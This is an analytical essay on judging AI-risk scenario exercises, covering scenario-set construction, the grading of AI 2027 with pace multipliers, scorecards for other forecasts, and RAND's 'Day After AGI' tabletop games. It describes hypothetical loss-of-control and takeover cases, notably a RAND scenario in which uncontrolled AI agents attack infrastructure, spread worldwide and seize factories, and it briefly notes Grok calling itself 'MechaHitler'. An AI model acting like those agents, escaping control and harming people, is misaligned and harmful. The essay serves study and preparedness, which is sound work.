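# How to judge scenario exercises and foresight work about catastrophic AI risk

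## What AI risk scenario exercises are and why they are hard to judge

A scenario exercise is structured work that describes a possible future or plays it out. It can be one written story, a set of contrasting stories, or a session in which people act as decision-makers in an invented crisis. Planners have used such exercises for decades on war, energy and climate. Exercises about AI risk cover ways advanced AI could do damage on a very large scale. For example, someone might design a pathogen with a model's help, two states might go to war in a race for the technology, or people might lose control of the systems they have built.

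Governments and AI companies are under some pressure to act on this work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review from the US research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. It advises US agencies to include AI scenarios in their contingency planning, including the near-term arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It also recommends that the leading laboratories track how far AI systems have taken over AI research. In the foreword to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), Angela McLean, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, writes that people across government have already tested policies against an earlier set of scenarios.

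A weather service that forecasts a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts, anyone can check how often it did. A scenario about losing control of AI can't be checked this way. The event has not happened, it may happen at most once, and if it does happen, there may be no one able to check the forecast.

### Four kinds of exercise

A scenario forecast tells a single story about the future, with dates and claims that readers can later check. AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is probably the best-known one about AI. A set of contrasting scenarios describes several futures and treats none of them as the expected one. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, has five core stories with two endings each. They range from a stall in AI progress to an intelligence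 explosion, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement.

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers who face an invented crisis, as in RAND's "Day After AGI" series. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for developments that could matter later and that few people have noticed yet. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) comes close to a horizon scan for AI. Software looks for relevant news and signals, human experts review the results, and the Institute revises its three-year outlook as it goes. Horizon scanners look for weak signals, which are early and ambiguous evidence of a change that may become important. An indicator is a more definite, observable fact that the authors name in advance and whose appearance would show that one scenario is becoming more likely than another.

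The types of exercise overlap, and a written scenario often supplies the plot for a tabletop exercise. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of the available methods, usefully distinguishes scenario planning, in which participants explore futures as a team, from wargames, in which they take opposing roles to see which strategies emerge.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, popularized the method in the 1950s as a way of thinking through nuclear wars that nobody had fought. Planners at the oil company Shell adapted it to business from the late 1960s. Much of today's corporate and government practice comes from Shell's version.

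### From uncertainties to a story

A scenario set starts with a list of important factors that could go either way. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25, which it calls parameters, and cut them to nine. Each is a yes-or-no question with a definition attached. One is whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. Another is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have set up a binding framework restricting the development of the most powerful models. The Centre dropped public backlash because it saw it as a cause of things already on the list, and job losses because it saw them as a consequence. These choices are reasonable, but they narrow what the scenarios can be about. None of the nine questions covers the case in which a Chinese developer is ahead, so that possibility can only come in later, when the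 Centre writes the scenarios.

If the first parameter can take *v*₁ values, the second *v*₂, and so on up to the *n*th, the number of possible futures is the product *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ (Ritchey, 2015, *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*). Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 futures. Reading one a minute without stopping would take more than 18 years. Authors must therefore decide how to select among them.

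Ritchey has a working group compare values in pairs. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each of those contains 25 pairs of values, so the group makes 1,125 judgements about whether two values can coexist. When it decides that two values cannot, it strikes out all 5⁸ = 390,625 futures that contain both. The group may rule out a pair on logical grounds or because of what it knows about the world. Ritchey also allows normative grounds, where the group finds a pairing unwise or wrong. Normative grounds suit policy design, but in a set meant to show what could go wrong, they would remove futures because nobody wants them.

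Combining parameters is a lot of work, but it is useful because they interact, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out. For example, someone who would rather have AGI in 20 years than in five might change their mind if they learned that AGI is easy to make safe. The group reports the number of combinations in two published studies, Hua and Belfield's on EU competition law and Kilian and colleagues' on the risks of high-level AI. The table lists both studies alongside the two institutional sets.

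| Project | Parameters | Possible combinations | What the authors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and Belfield | 5 | 486 | No combinations; they mostly assessed one parameter at a time |
| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 15,116,544 | 4 scenarios, from clusters of expert forecasts |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | 5 | 32 | 13 after consistency checks, then 5 by expert vote |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 512 | About 10 narratives, later 5 scenarios with two endings each |

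The reasons for discarding scenarios matter to anyone who later treats the remaining set as evidence. The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It ruled out an escalating US–China race without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would not become a national security priority without such automation. This is debatable, since both governments could spend heavily just because they expect AI research to be automated. The Centre also left out the future in which anyone can download very powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says it did so because misuse was more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable, not because that future was unlikely. The number of bad endings in the set therefore reflects the Centre's priorities, and readers can't use it to estimate how likely such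 endings are.

The Centre then drafted its stories year by year and sought comments from 20 experts. Some of their comments changed the plot. In early drafts the arms race led to acute conflict, but after reviewers suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, the Centre wrote both endings. Competitive Chinese models such as DeepSeek's appeared during the project, which ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and the Centre had to revise the stories to account for them.

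In a scenario forecast, the author picks one path and follows it instead of listing combinations. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, the organisers' account of one such session, describes how each participant wrote a story in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence, then discussed and revised it in a group of three. In a tabletop exercise, the organisers set an opening crisis and assign roles, and the players' choices determine the rest. Avin warns that gaps in the group's knowledge can slow or derail a role-play, and that much depends on the facilitators' skill. Afterwards, the organisers usually write an after-action report, which gives their own account of what happened and what they conclude from it. Horizon scanners work in the other direction, starting with scattered present facts and looking for a future that would make sense of them.

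People draw conclusions from scenarios mostly by testing a plan against each one. The Government Office for Science tells policy teams to ask what each scenario would mean for their area and how their policy would have to change. It left UK government action out of its scenarios so that users could try out their own policies.

Neither the Government Office for Science nor the Centre attaches a likelihood to any scenario. They claim only that each one is plausible, meaning that it could happen for reasons one can state. The Government Office for Science adds that the real future will contain elements of each scenario and may move from one into another. This is sensible advice for a planner, but it also means that hardly any outcome could be evidence against the set of scenarios.

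### Four obstacles to judging an exercise

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. An AI catastrophe has no base rate because, as Convergence Analysis notes, nobody can count how often humanity has come safely through the arrival of transformative AI and how often it has failed. Without past cases, we also can't check whether forecasts are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and it takes many events to check this.

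A single outcome can reveal little about which forecaster to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2035 a 20% chance and another gives it 2%. If 2035 passes without a catastrophe, the first had given that outcome an 80% chance and the second 98%. The ratio is about 0.82, which should barely shift anyone's trust from the first forecaster to the second. With fifty independent questions of this kind, all passing without a catastrophe, the ratio would fall below one in ten thousand, enough to settle which forecaster was more accurate. If the catastrophe does happen, the evidence favours the first forecaster by ten to one, but it comes too late to be of much use.

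Scenarios are also hard to judge because many of their claims depend on decisions that nobody has taken yet. A story may assume that Washington restricts open models, or that no treaty comes about. Such claims should be stated as conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event on the assumption that another event or decision has occurred. Participants in the *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* made some when they estimated their median date for superintelligence on the assumption that a colleague's story had come true up to a given stage. Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts in this form, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance. But nobody can score a conditional forecast directly if its condition never comes about. And if a government acts on a warning and no disaster follows, the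 record looks the same as it would if the warning had been groundless.

Vague wording makes scenarios even harder to judge. The Centre for Future Generations includes both precise and vague definitions in the same list. It counts powerful open-weight models as present once the weights of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations are public, which an outsider with decent data could check. It counts scalable alignment as present once somebody knows a method that robustly makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even where humans can no longer judge the output. It is hard to imagine an observation that would show whether this condition had been met. The narratives are even vaguer. In the story about stalled progress, specialised agents in 2025 are "starting to gain real traction", which is true of almost any product with customers. The choice of definition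 can also change a forecast date by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median year was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The remaining obstacle is reflexivity, the effect of a forecast or scenario on the events it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about progress in computer chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to keep. Forecasts of rapid AI progress, unlike weather forecasts, can also affect what they predict. They can attract money and talent that help bring the progress about, or prompt regulation that slows it.

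Careful authors can remove much of the vague wording from a scenario, but they cannot supply a base rate or stop readers from reacting to it. More precise wording also doesn't make the catastrophe itself easier to score, because the claims that are easiest to state precisely tend to be about nearer and smaller things, such as the size of a training run.

### What the exercises are supposed to be good for

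People who defend this work give three reasons for its value. The first is that a scenario is useful if the world turns out to resemble it, and its checkable claims help readers judge how well its authors understand the subject. The second is that writing or playing a scenario prompts discussion and learning, which are valuable whatever happens later. The third is that scenarios provide early warning, because people who have thought a future through will recognise its first signs sooner.

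Many practitioners hold more than one of these views. The organisers of the *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* hoped that writing would clarify people's opinions and turn up considerations they had missed, but they also wanted to record qualitative forecasts to compare with reality. The Government Office for Science lists early warning alongside policy testing, contingency planning and challenging orthodox thinking. Having several aims is fine, but it lets authors relabel a failed forecast as a conversation starter, so it helps to know which benefit they claimed before the outcome was known.

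## The case for judging scenarios by accuracy

When a scenario makes checkable claims, its authors and readers can learn from the ones that turn out to be wrong. Suppose an author writes that AI systems will score 85% on a coding test by the summer, and the best one scores 75%. The author overestimated something and can look for the cause. If the author had written only that coding tools would get better, the 75% score wouldn't have revealed the error.

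An official who prepares for five merely plausible scenarios uses time and money that could have gone to preparing for others. If no event could count against any of the five, the official has little reason to choose them over the rest.

Checking accuracy also helps when experts disagree. One may expect superintelligence within three years while another doesn't expect it for decades, and each can tell a coherent story. They will probably also disagree about some smaller things that could happen next year. Checking those predictions is one of the few ways to learn who understands the subject better before the big question is settled.

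Judging scenarios by accuracy works only if different people can grade the same scenario and get roughly the same result. AI 2027 is a good test case because it contains many numbers that others can check, and its authors have since graded it publicly several times.

### AI 2027 and the pace multiplier

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few scenarios whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional US company that stands in for whichever real one is ahead. By late 2025 OpenBrain has Agent-1, a model especially good at speeding up AI research. Coding automation follows in early 2026, and in mid-2026 the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects to catch up. During 2027 OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. The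 authors drew on trend extrapolation, wargames and expert comments. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. Both men are among its authors and work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind it. Their method has four steps:

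1. Write a detailed, concrete trajectory of how you think the future will go.
2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or heading somewhere else entirely. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Make your forecast faster or slower to match.

They express the speed as a pace multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 they estimated it at about 0.65 for the quantitative predictions and judged that most of the qualitative ones were on schedule.

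To turn a multiplier into a date, the AI Futures Project counts from April 2025, when the scenario came out, and divides the elapsed time by the multiplier:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) ÷ pace multiplier

In AI 2027, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence lasts from the start of 2027 to the start of 2028, or from 1.75 to 2.75 years after publication. Dividing those figures by the multiplier of 0.65 gives 2.69 and 4.23 years, so the takeoff would begin at 2027.94 and end at 2029.48. These are the "late-2027 to mid-2029" dates that Lifland and Kokotajlo report. The table applies the same formula to other multipliers that they and their colleagues have published.

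| Pace multiplier | Origin | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest of the main averages, February 2026 | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure, February 2026 | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 0.75 | Preliminary update, July 2026 | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of single predictions, February 2026 | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 0.90 | Top of the range, August 2026 | Early 2027 | Spring 2028 |

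Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the stretched dates because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down. With that adjustment, their model gave a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's own median for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

The multiplier is positive whenever the measures have risen at all, even if the scenario has failed. Suppose AI progress had stopped at the end of 2025. After nine months at 0.65, the world would have covered about half a year of the story. A grader at the end of 2026 would still get a multiplier of 0.28, which a reader could mistake for a slow version of AI 2027. The third step is meant to catch this by having graders judge direction before speed. But Lifland and Kokotajlo don't specify what result would show that the world was heading in a different direction.

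Early multipliers are also noisy. If a milestone due nine months after publication arrives three months late, the multiplier is 9/12, or 0.75. The same delay on a milestone due after 27 months gives 0.9. The February grade covered only nine months, so a few product launches or funding rounds could move it a lot. Valuation, for example, scored 44% then, but a few months later Lifland thought it was about on trend.

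### What the scenario got right and wrong in 2025

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead over other top US companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of software problems taken from real projects. The best score was 72% when the authors made their prediction. They expected it to rise by 13 points, but it rose by 2.5. The case for judging scenarios by accuracy depends on clear misses like this one. However, as a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noted, OpenAI now considers the benchmark a poor measure of frontier coding, because some of its tests are faulty and models have seen solutions in training. The small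 rise is therefore weaker evidence of slow progress than it seemed at the time.

The predictions about money were more accurate. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, although valuation was about four months behind the prediction. The authors judged that computing power had mostly grown at the predicted pace, except possibly for the size of the largest single training run. Their best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they stressed that companies reveal very little about this.

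Uplift, or how much AI speeds up AI research, is the measure that matters most to the plot because the whole takeoff depends on it. Lifland and Kokotajlo found it well behind schedule. It is also the measure with the worst data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with open-source developers using early-2025 tools and found that they took longer on tasks when they could use AI. Anthropic surveyed its own technical staff, whose median estimate was a twofold speed-up in coding. The settings and tools differ, but a grader who can choose between these results has a lot of freedom in scoring the scenario.

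Many of AI 2027's qualitative predictions held up well. It predicted that AI companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a meal, but that few people would use them much. It also predicted that specialised coding agents would start changing programmers' work. Lifland and Kokotajlo count both predictions as broadly correct, though they concede that people did not use coding agents much through Slack or Teams. They also admit that one of their correct predictions was easy. OpenBrain has a written document setting out how its models should behave, but real companies already had such documents when the scenario came out.

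Other verdicts are more doubtful. AI 2027 has no incidents in 2025 as extreme as the chatbot outbursts of 2023–2024, but that year Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself MechaHitler. Lifland and Kokotajlo list this only as a potential counterexample, because users had partly provoked it and a footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompt.

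They also rate the prediction about bioweapons as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models into stricter risk categories. A commenter objected that Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out needing the stricter category. A company's decision to be careful is weak evidence that its model could help a terrorist.

### How the grader's choices change the grade

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 quantitative predictions and grouped them into categories. When they averaged the categories, they got 58–66%, depending on the kind of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project explains in a footnote that seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly on pace, so a direct average gives computing power a lot of weight. If those seven had averaged 95%, for example, the other eight would have had to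 average about 58% for the overall mean to be 75%.

The authors preferred the category average because they care more about what AI systems can do than about the computing power behind them. This is reasonable, and it gave them the less flattering number, which counts in their favour. But they explained the weighting after they knew the results, and someone who thinks computing power drives everything else could defend 84% just as easily. Predictions within a category tend to succeed or fail together, so 15 predictions provide much less evidence than 15 independent ones would.

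The low grade for uplift, 17%, comes mostly from a revised starting point. Kokotajlo and Lifland's group wrote AI 2027 before METR published its trial, and they overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research. They later lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the beginning of the story, so uplift showed almost no progress against the original numbers even though it had grown during the year. In reply to a reader, the group wrote that this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh. They have a point about the speed of change, but the record should include the miss because readers also relied on the estimated level, which was wrong.

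Another problem arose from an error in a graph. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. At the 80% success rate, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 forecasting model. But the graph originally shared with the public contained an error, and progress ran at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it showed. The higher figure is the relevant one for testing the forecasting model, but 0.66 should be used to hold the forecasters to what they told the public, because that is the curve people saw. Lifland and Kokotajlo published both figures, so readers can use either.

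The choice of model also affects future grades. Under the April 2025 model, an on-schedule time horizon for the end of 2026 is about three working weeks. Under a newer model from the same group, it is about a year, more than 15 times as long. A result in between would be ahead of schedule under the April 2025 model but behind under the newer one.

Loose wording makes it even harder to agree on grades. AI 2027 says that OpenBrain's models are "frequently updated", which its authors counted as a successful prediction. One reader took the phrase to mean daily or weekly retraining and gave it a B-minus to a B. Another reader noticed that, on AI 2027's own graph, Agent-1 needs an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work, and no public model was close to that at the end of 2025. The reader asked how predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct if nothing like Agent-1 existed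 yet. This is a good question because the qualitative and quantitative grades seem inconsistent with each other.

### The revisions of 2026

In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in a note added to their February post that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%. The AI Futures Project's August update gave a range of 70–90%. Some of the rise probably reflects faster progress, but the group also changed its method. It removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing-power predictions for late 2025, and began to estimate uplift separately for public models and for those that companies use internally.

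Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but it makes less sense for judging how accurate the scenario was, because it removes the SWE-bench miss from the average. The group disclosed the changes and published a spreadsheet with the details. A reader who sees only the two headline figures would still think that AI 2027 had become more accurate by itself.

The August update also covers the first half of 2026. The group considers its early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, since the Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects. In the story, OpenBrain has also reached a level of security that the group doesn't think OpenAI or Anthropic has reached. The group's largest error was on how much the public cares about AI. The survey it had chosen as the measure showed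 no increase, and the group now wonders whether it should have picked a better one. It may be right, but authors rarely question a measure when the result supports their forecast.

A small discrepancy between two copies of this update shows how forgiving such verdicts can be. In the scenario, Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones. The blog version puts the real gap at about seven months and calls the prediction basically right. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the copy on a discussion forum, puts it at about four months and reaches the same verdict, though it adds that the index used for the comparison arguably understates the gap. If four and seven months both confirm a prediction of six, the authors should have stated in advance how large an error would count as a miss.

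By November 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Lifland's conclusion that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In February, this acceleration had been the scenario's weakest result. METR was very uncertain, though, and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland nonetheless moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, which is a big change to base largely on one report about one company.

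### Comparing AI 2027 with other forecasts

A pace of 65% means little without a standard to compare it with, and the authors' own beliefs are one possible standard. In November 2025 they added a note to AI 2027 explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, about two years after publication. Lifland's median was 2030, roughly five years after publication, which implied about 40% of the scenario's pace. So at 65%, progress was slower than in the scenario but well ahead of Lifland's median. People who grade only the scenario miss this, and they may also credit or blame the authors for a date they didn't quite believe.

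Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. Respondents also predicted only about half the combined revenue that the leading AI companies earned. AI 2027 also overestimated the benchmark score but was much more accurate on revenue.

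Over a longer period, however, most people underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. AI 2027 seems to belong near the company leaders, since it also predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. Ranking it properly would require scoring all of these forecasters on the same claims. Todd also had a stake in the result, since he was grading an article of his own.

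### What outside graders found

Outside graders have less reason to be lenient, but they face the same choices about what to count. One independent tracker covers 53 predictions from AI 2027. In April 2026, 14 were rated as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as "emerging" and nine as not yet testable. Counting the first three groups as successes gives a rate of 51% (27 of 53). Excluding the predictions that were not yet testable raises it to 61% (27 of 44), and excluding the emerging ones as well raises it to 87% (27 of 31).

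He considers his result broadly in line with the authors' February grading, but one is a share of successful predictions and the other is a speed, and their closeness is mostly a coincidence. He also uses that grading as a reference point for his verdicts, so the two aren't fully independent.

His most interesting finding is that dangers have tended to arrive earlier than the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. In the scenario, a model becomes an exceptional hacker in early 2027. About a year before that date, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws, even though most capabilities were behind the scenario's predictions at the time. An overall pace multiplier would hide this pattern, which matters to anyone preparing for AI risks, but the evidence for it so far comes from a small number of cases.

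The writer Ramez Naam reaches a much harsher verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by using a different measure, based on data that OpenAI and Google released about their researchers' everyday use of AI. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam's correction for unclear or impossible requests. He calculates that AI 2027 overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can complete by more than a factor of 100.

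The same forecast had scored 1.04 on METR's benchmark only months earlier. Both results can be correct, because AI 2027 used METR's definition of task length and, as Naam acknowledges, predicted a gap between benchmark tasks and real work. A hundredfold error is also less serious than it sounds under exponential growth, because it amounts to fewer than seven doublings, which would take a little over two years if time horizons doubled every four months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario implies, so the error was growing. For an official who wants to know how close companies are to automating their research, Naam's comparison is more useful than the benchmark, even if it is a harder standard than the one AI 2027 adopted.

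Graders of another well-known forecast have had similar trouble. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027, enormous spending on computing power and an arms race between the US and China. A March 2026 scorecard, which relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for its analysis, listed AI revenue as his clearest miss. He had expected an annual rate of $100 billion by the middle of 2026, and the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. One reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two was not bad, especially with three months to go.

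Another grader wrote a scorecard at the two-year mark and chose a different prediction as the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had written that open-source models would fade and that secret methods would give US companies a lasting advantage. In mid-2026 the best open models from China were only about three to six months behind. The grader marked this prediction as wrong, three others as on track, two as open and two as too early to judge. Critics answered that open models were still behind and that investors clearly believed in the leading companies' advantage. The grader then conceded that Aschenbrenner had made two separate claims, and that a reader could call the one about open models fading wrong and the one about a lasting advantage undecided.

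Graders can also distort a result by leaving things out. A reader of the March scorecard pointed out that it barely covered the arms race with China, which much of the essay's argument depends on. The organiser agreed and added a section. The second grader admits that scorecards, including his own, favour precise claims over strategic ones that may matter more.

The second scorecard has two features worth copying. Its creator graded each claim as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it, so neither critics nor defenders can pick a more convenient reading later. He also stated what would change each verdict. For open-source models, he would reconsider if the gap grew beyond about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

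Simpler forecasts avoid some of these disputes. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses, which gives a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. Because each prediction has a fixed deadline, a failed one can't be excused as merely slow. But the hit rate doesn't measure how hard the predictions were, and 48% would be poor for safe predictions but excellent for long shots. Judging the record would require a probability for each prediction.

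### The 2021 scenario behind AI 2027's reputation

Many people took AI 2027 seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", published in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. A reader who went back to it in 2025 found that it anticipated models that reason at length, elaborate software built around language models and heavy investment in apps that don't quite work. It also anticipated the argument about how shallow the models' understanding is. Kokotajlo has acknowledged at least one significant miss: AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

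This is an impressive record for a story that covered five years, but it is only one scenario by one person. People cite it because it turned out well, and they have forgotten most of the other forecasts from 2021. Kokotajlo recalls that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic thought it was about right at the time, so part of his success may have come from knowing what well-informed insiders already expected. He doesn't see this as a criticism, since he thinks the best way to predict is to watch the right things while nobody else does and then extrapolate simply. But far more people watch AI now, so that approach should give him less of an advantage than it did in 2021.

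Kokotajlo also considers AI 2027 more speculative than his 2021 scenario, which extended fairly ordinary trends and described their effects on society. AI 2027 does the same for about two years, but then AI systems start to improve themselves and the story moves beyond familiar trends. He has said it would be a huge achievement if AI 2027 looked as accurate in 2029 as the older scenario did in 2025. Every grade so far covers the part of the story before the takeoff, and whether accuracy there is evidence about the later catastrophe is a separate dispute.

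## The case for judging exercises by the discussion and learning they produce

An exercise can be useful even if nothing in its story ever happens. Suppose officials act out a cyberattack by AI agents and discover that nobody in the room knows which agency could order a power company to disconnect its control systems. That gap already exists, so the officials can confirm it with a few phone calls and start closing it.

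On this view, an exercise should be judged by what its participants and readers learn. They might learn that a plan fails once someone tries to carry it out, or that a rival has good reasons to act in a way they hadn't expected. They can learn these things even if the scenario is a poor forecast.

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to forecasts of AGI. Defence planners disagree about how likely a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one anyway. Sarma and colleagues want officials to use AI forecasts in the same way, to structure scenarios. They advise concentrating on futures that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, especially those nobody has prepared for. Language models drafted most of the review and produced some false citations and overconfident claims, which the researchers had to correct. The merit of the argument about planning doesn't depend on who drafted it.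 But the review synthesises existing work, so it adds no new evidence that AI scenarios make governments better prepared.

Some simple arithmetic supports the argument. Preparing for a crisis is worth the money if

probability of the crisis × damage averted > cost of preparing

A response plan that costs $10 million and would avert $10 billion of damage is worth buying if the crisis has more than a 0.1% chance of happening. Forecasters who put the chance at 20% and 2% can both support the plan without settling their disagreement. But if the plan costs $1 billion, the threshold rises to 10%, and only the forecaster who estimated 20% should support it. Planners can therefore ignore disputes about probability when preparation is cheap, but not when the option is as costly as halting AI development.

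### One session of "The Day After AGI"

RAND's "Day After AGI" series is probably the largest set of exercises built on this idea. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario that RAND held over two months, starting in spring 2025.

Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of a department but doesn't have to imitate its real head. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume the world is much as it is now unless the organisers say otherwise.

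An expert opens the exercise by telling the players that someone has attacked robots, drones, autonomous vehicles and the control systems of water and power networks across the US, and that 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert and then discuss their aims and the courses of action their fictional staffs have drawn up.

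The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they said, the attack would be an act of war, and the US would have to forestall Chinese moves in places like the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players would want China in a broad coalition. If an AI system was acting on its own, the US and China would have to work together quickly to lock down networks. The US could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

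In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. All four groups wanted to strike back but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also wanted a back channel to China that had existed before the crisis. In one run, players realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks that any joint response would need.

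Players in two runs could not agree on what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that this would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. The group ends by making a recommendation to the president, and the facilitator asks the players what they now think of the advice they gave on the first turn.

Notetakers record the discussion, including capabilities that players seem to want but don't explicitly ask for. RAND analysts then compare the notes from different runs and write the after-action report. For this scenario, they listed seven issues that the players' decisions depended on, along with capabilities and response plans that the government might develop. The priorities were rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan made before the crisis.

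The main finding was that the government needs to be able to identify the attacker quickly. This is probably true, but the designers had withheld the attacker's identity and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty, so players would naturally want to know who it was. The point about compromised communications is more valuable because the players worked it out from the story and an agency can check today whether it has a secure alternative.

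The players' experience also matters. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the fourth run. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. A junior analyst can spot a real gap, but their choices reveal little about what a Treasury secretary would do. Smith and colleagues mostly attribute suggestions to "participants", so readers can't tell which came from people who had done the job.

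### What RAND found across the series

Girven, who works on the series at RAND, reported in October 2025 that the team had held 52 runs using nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players per two-hour session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise about an AI race with China. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then a US company claims to have reached it already and asks the government for support. Players who worried more about China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the US advantage for an understanding with China.

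Two officials who recommend opposite policies may think they disagree about the facts. Discussion during an exercise can help them see that they are worried about different dangers, but it can't establish which danger is greater.

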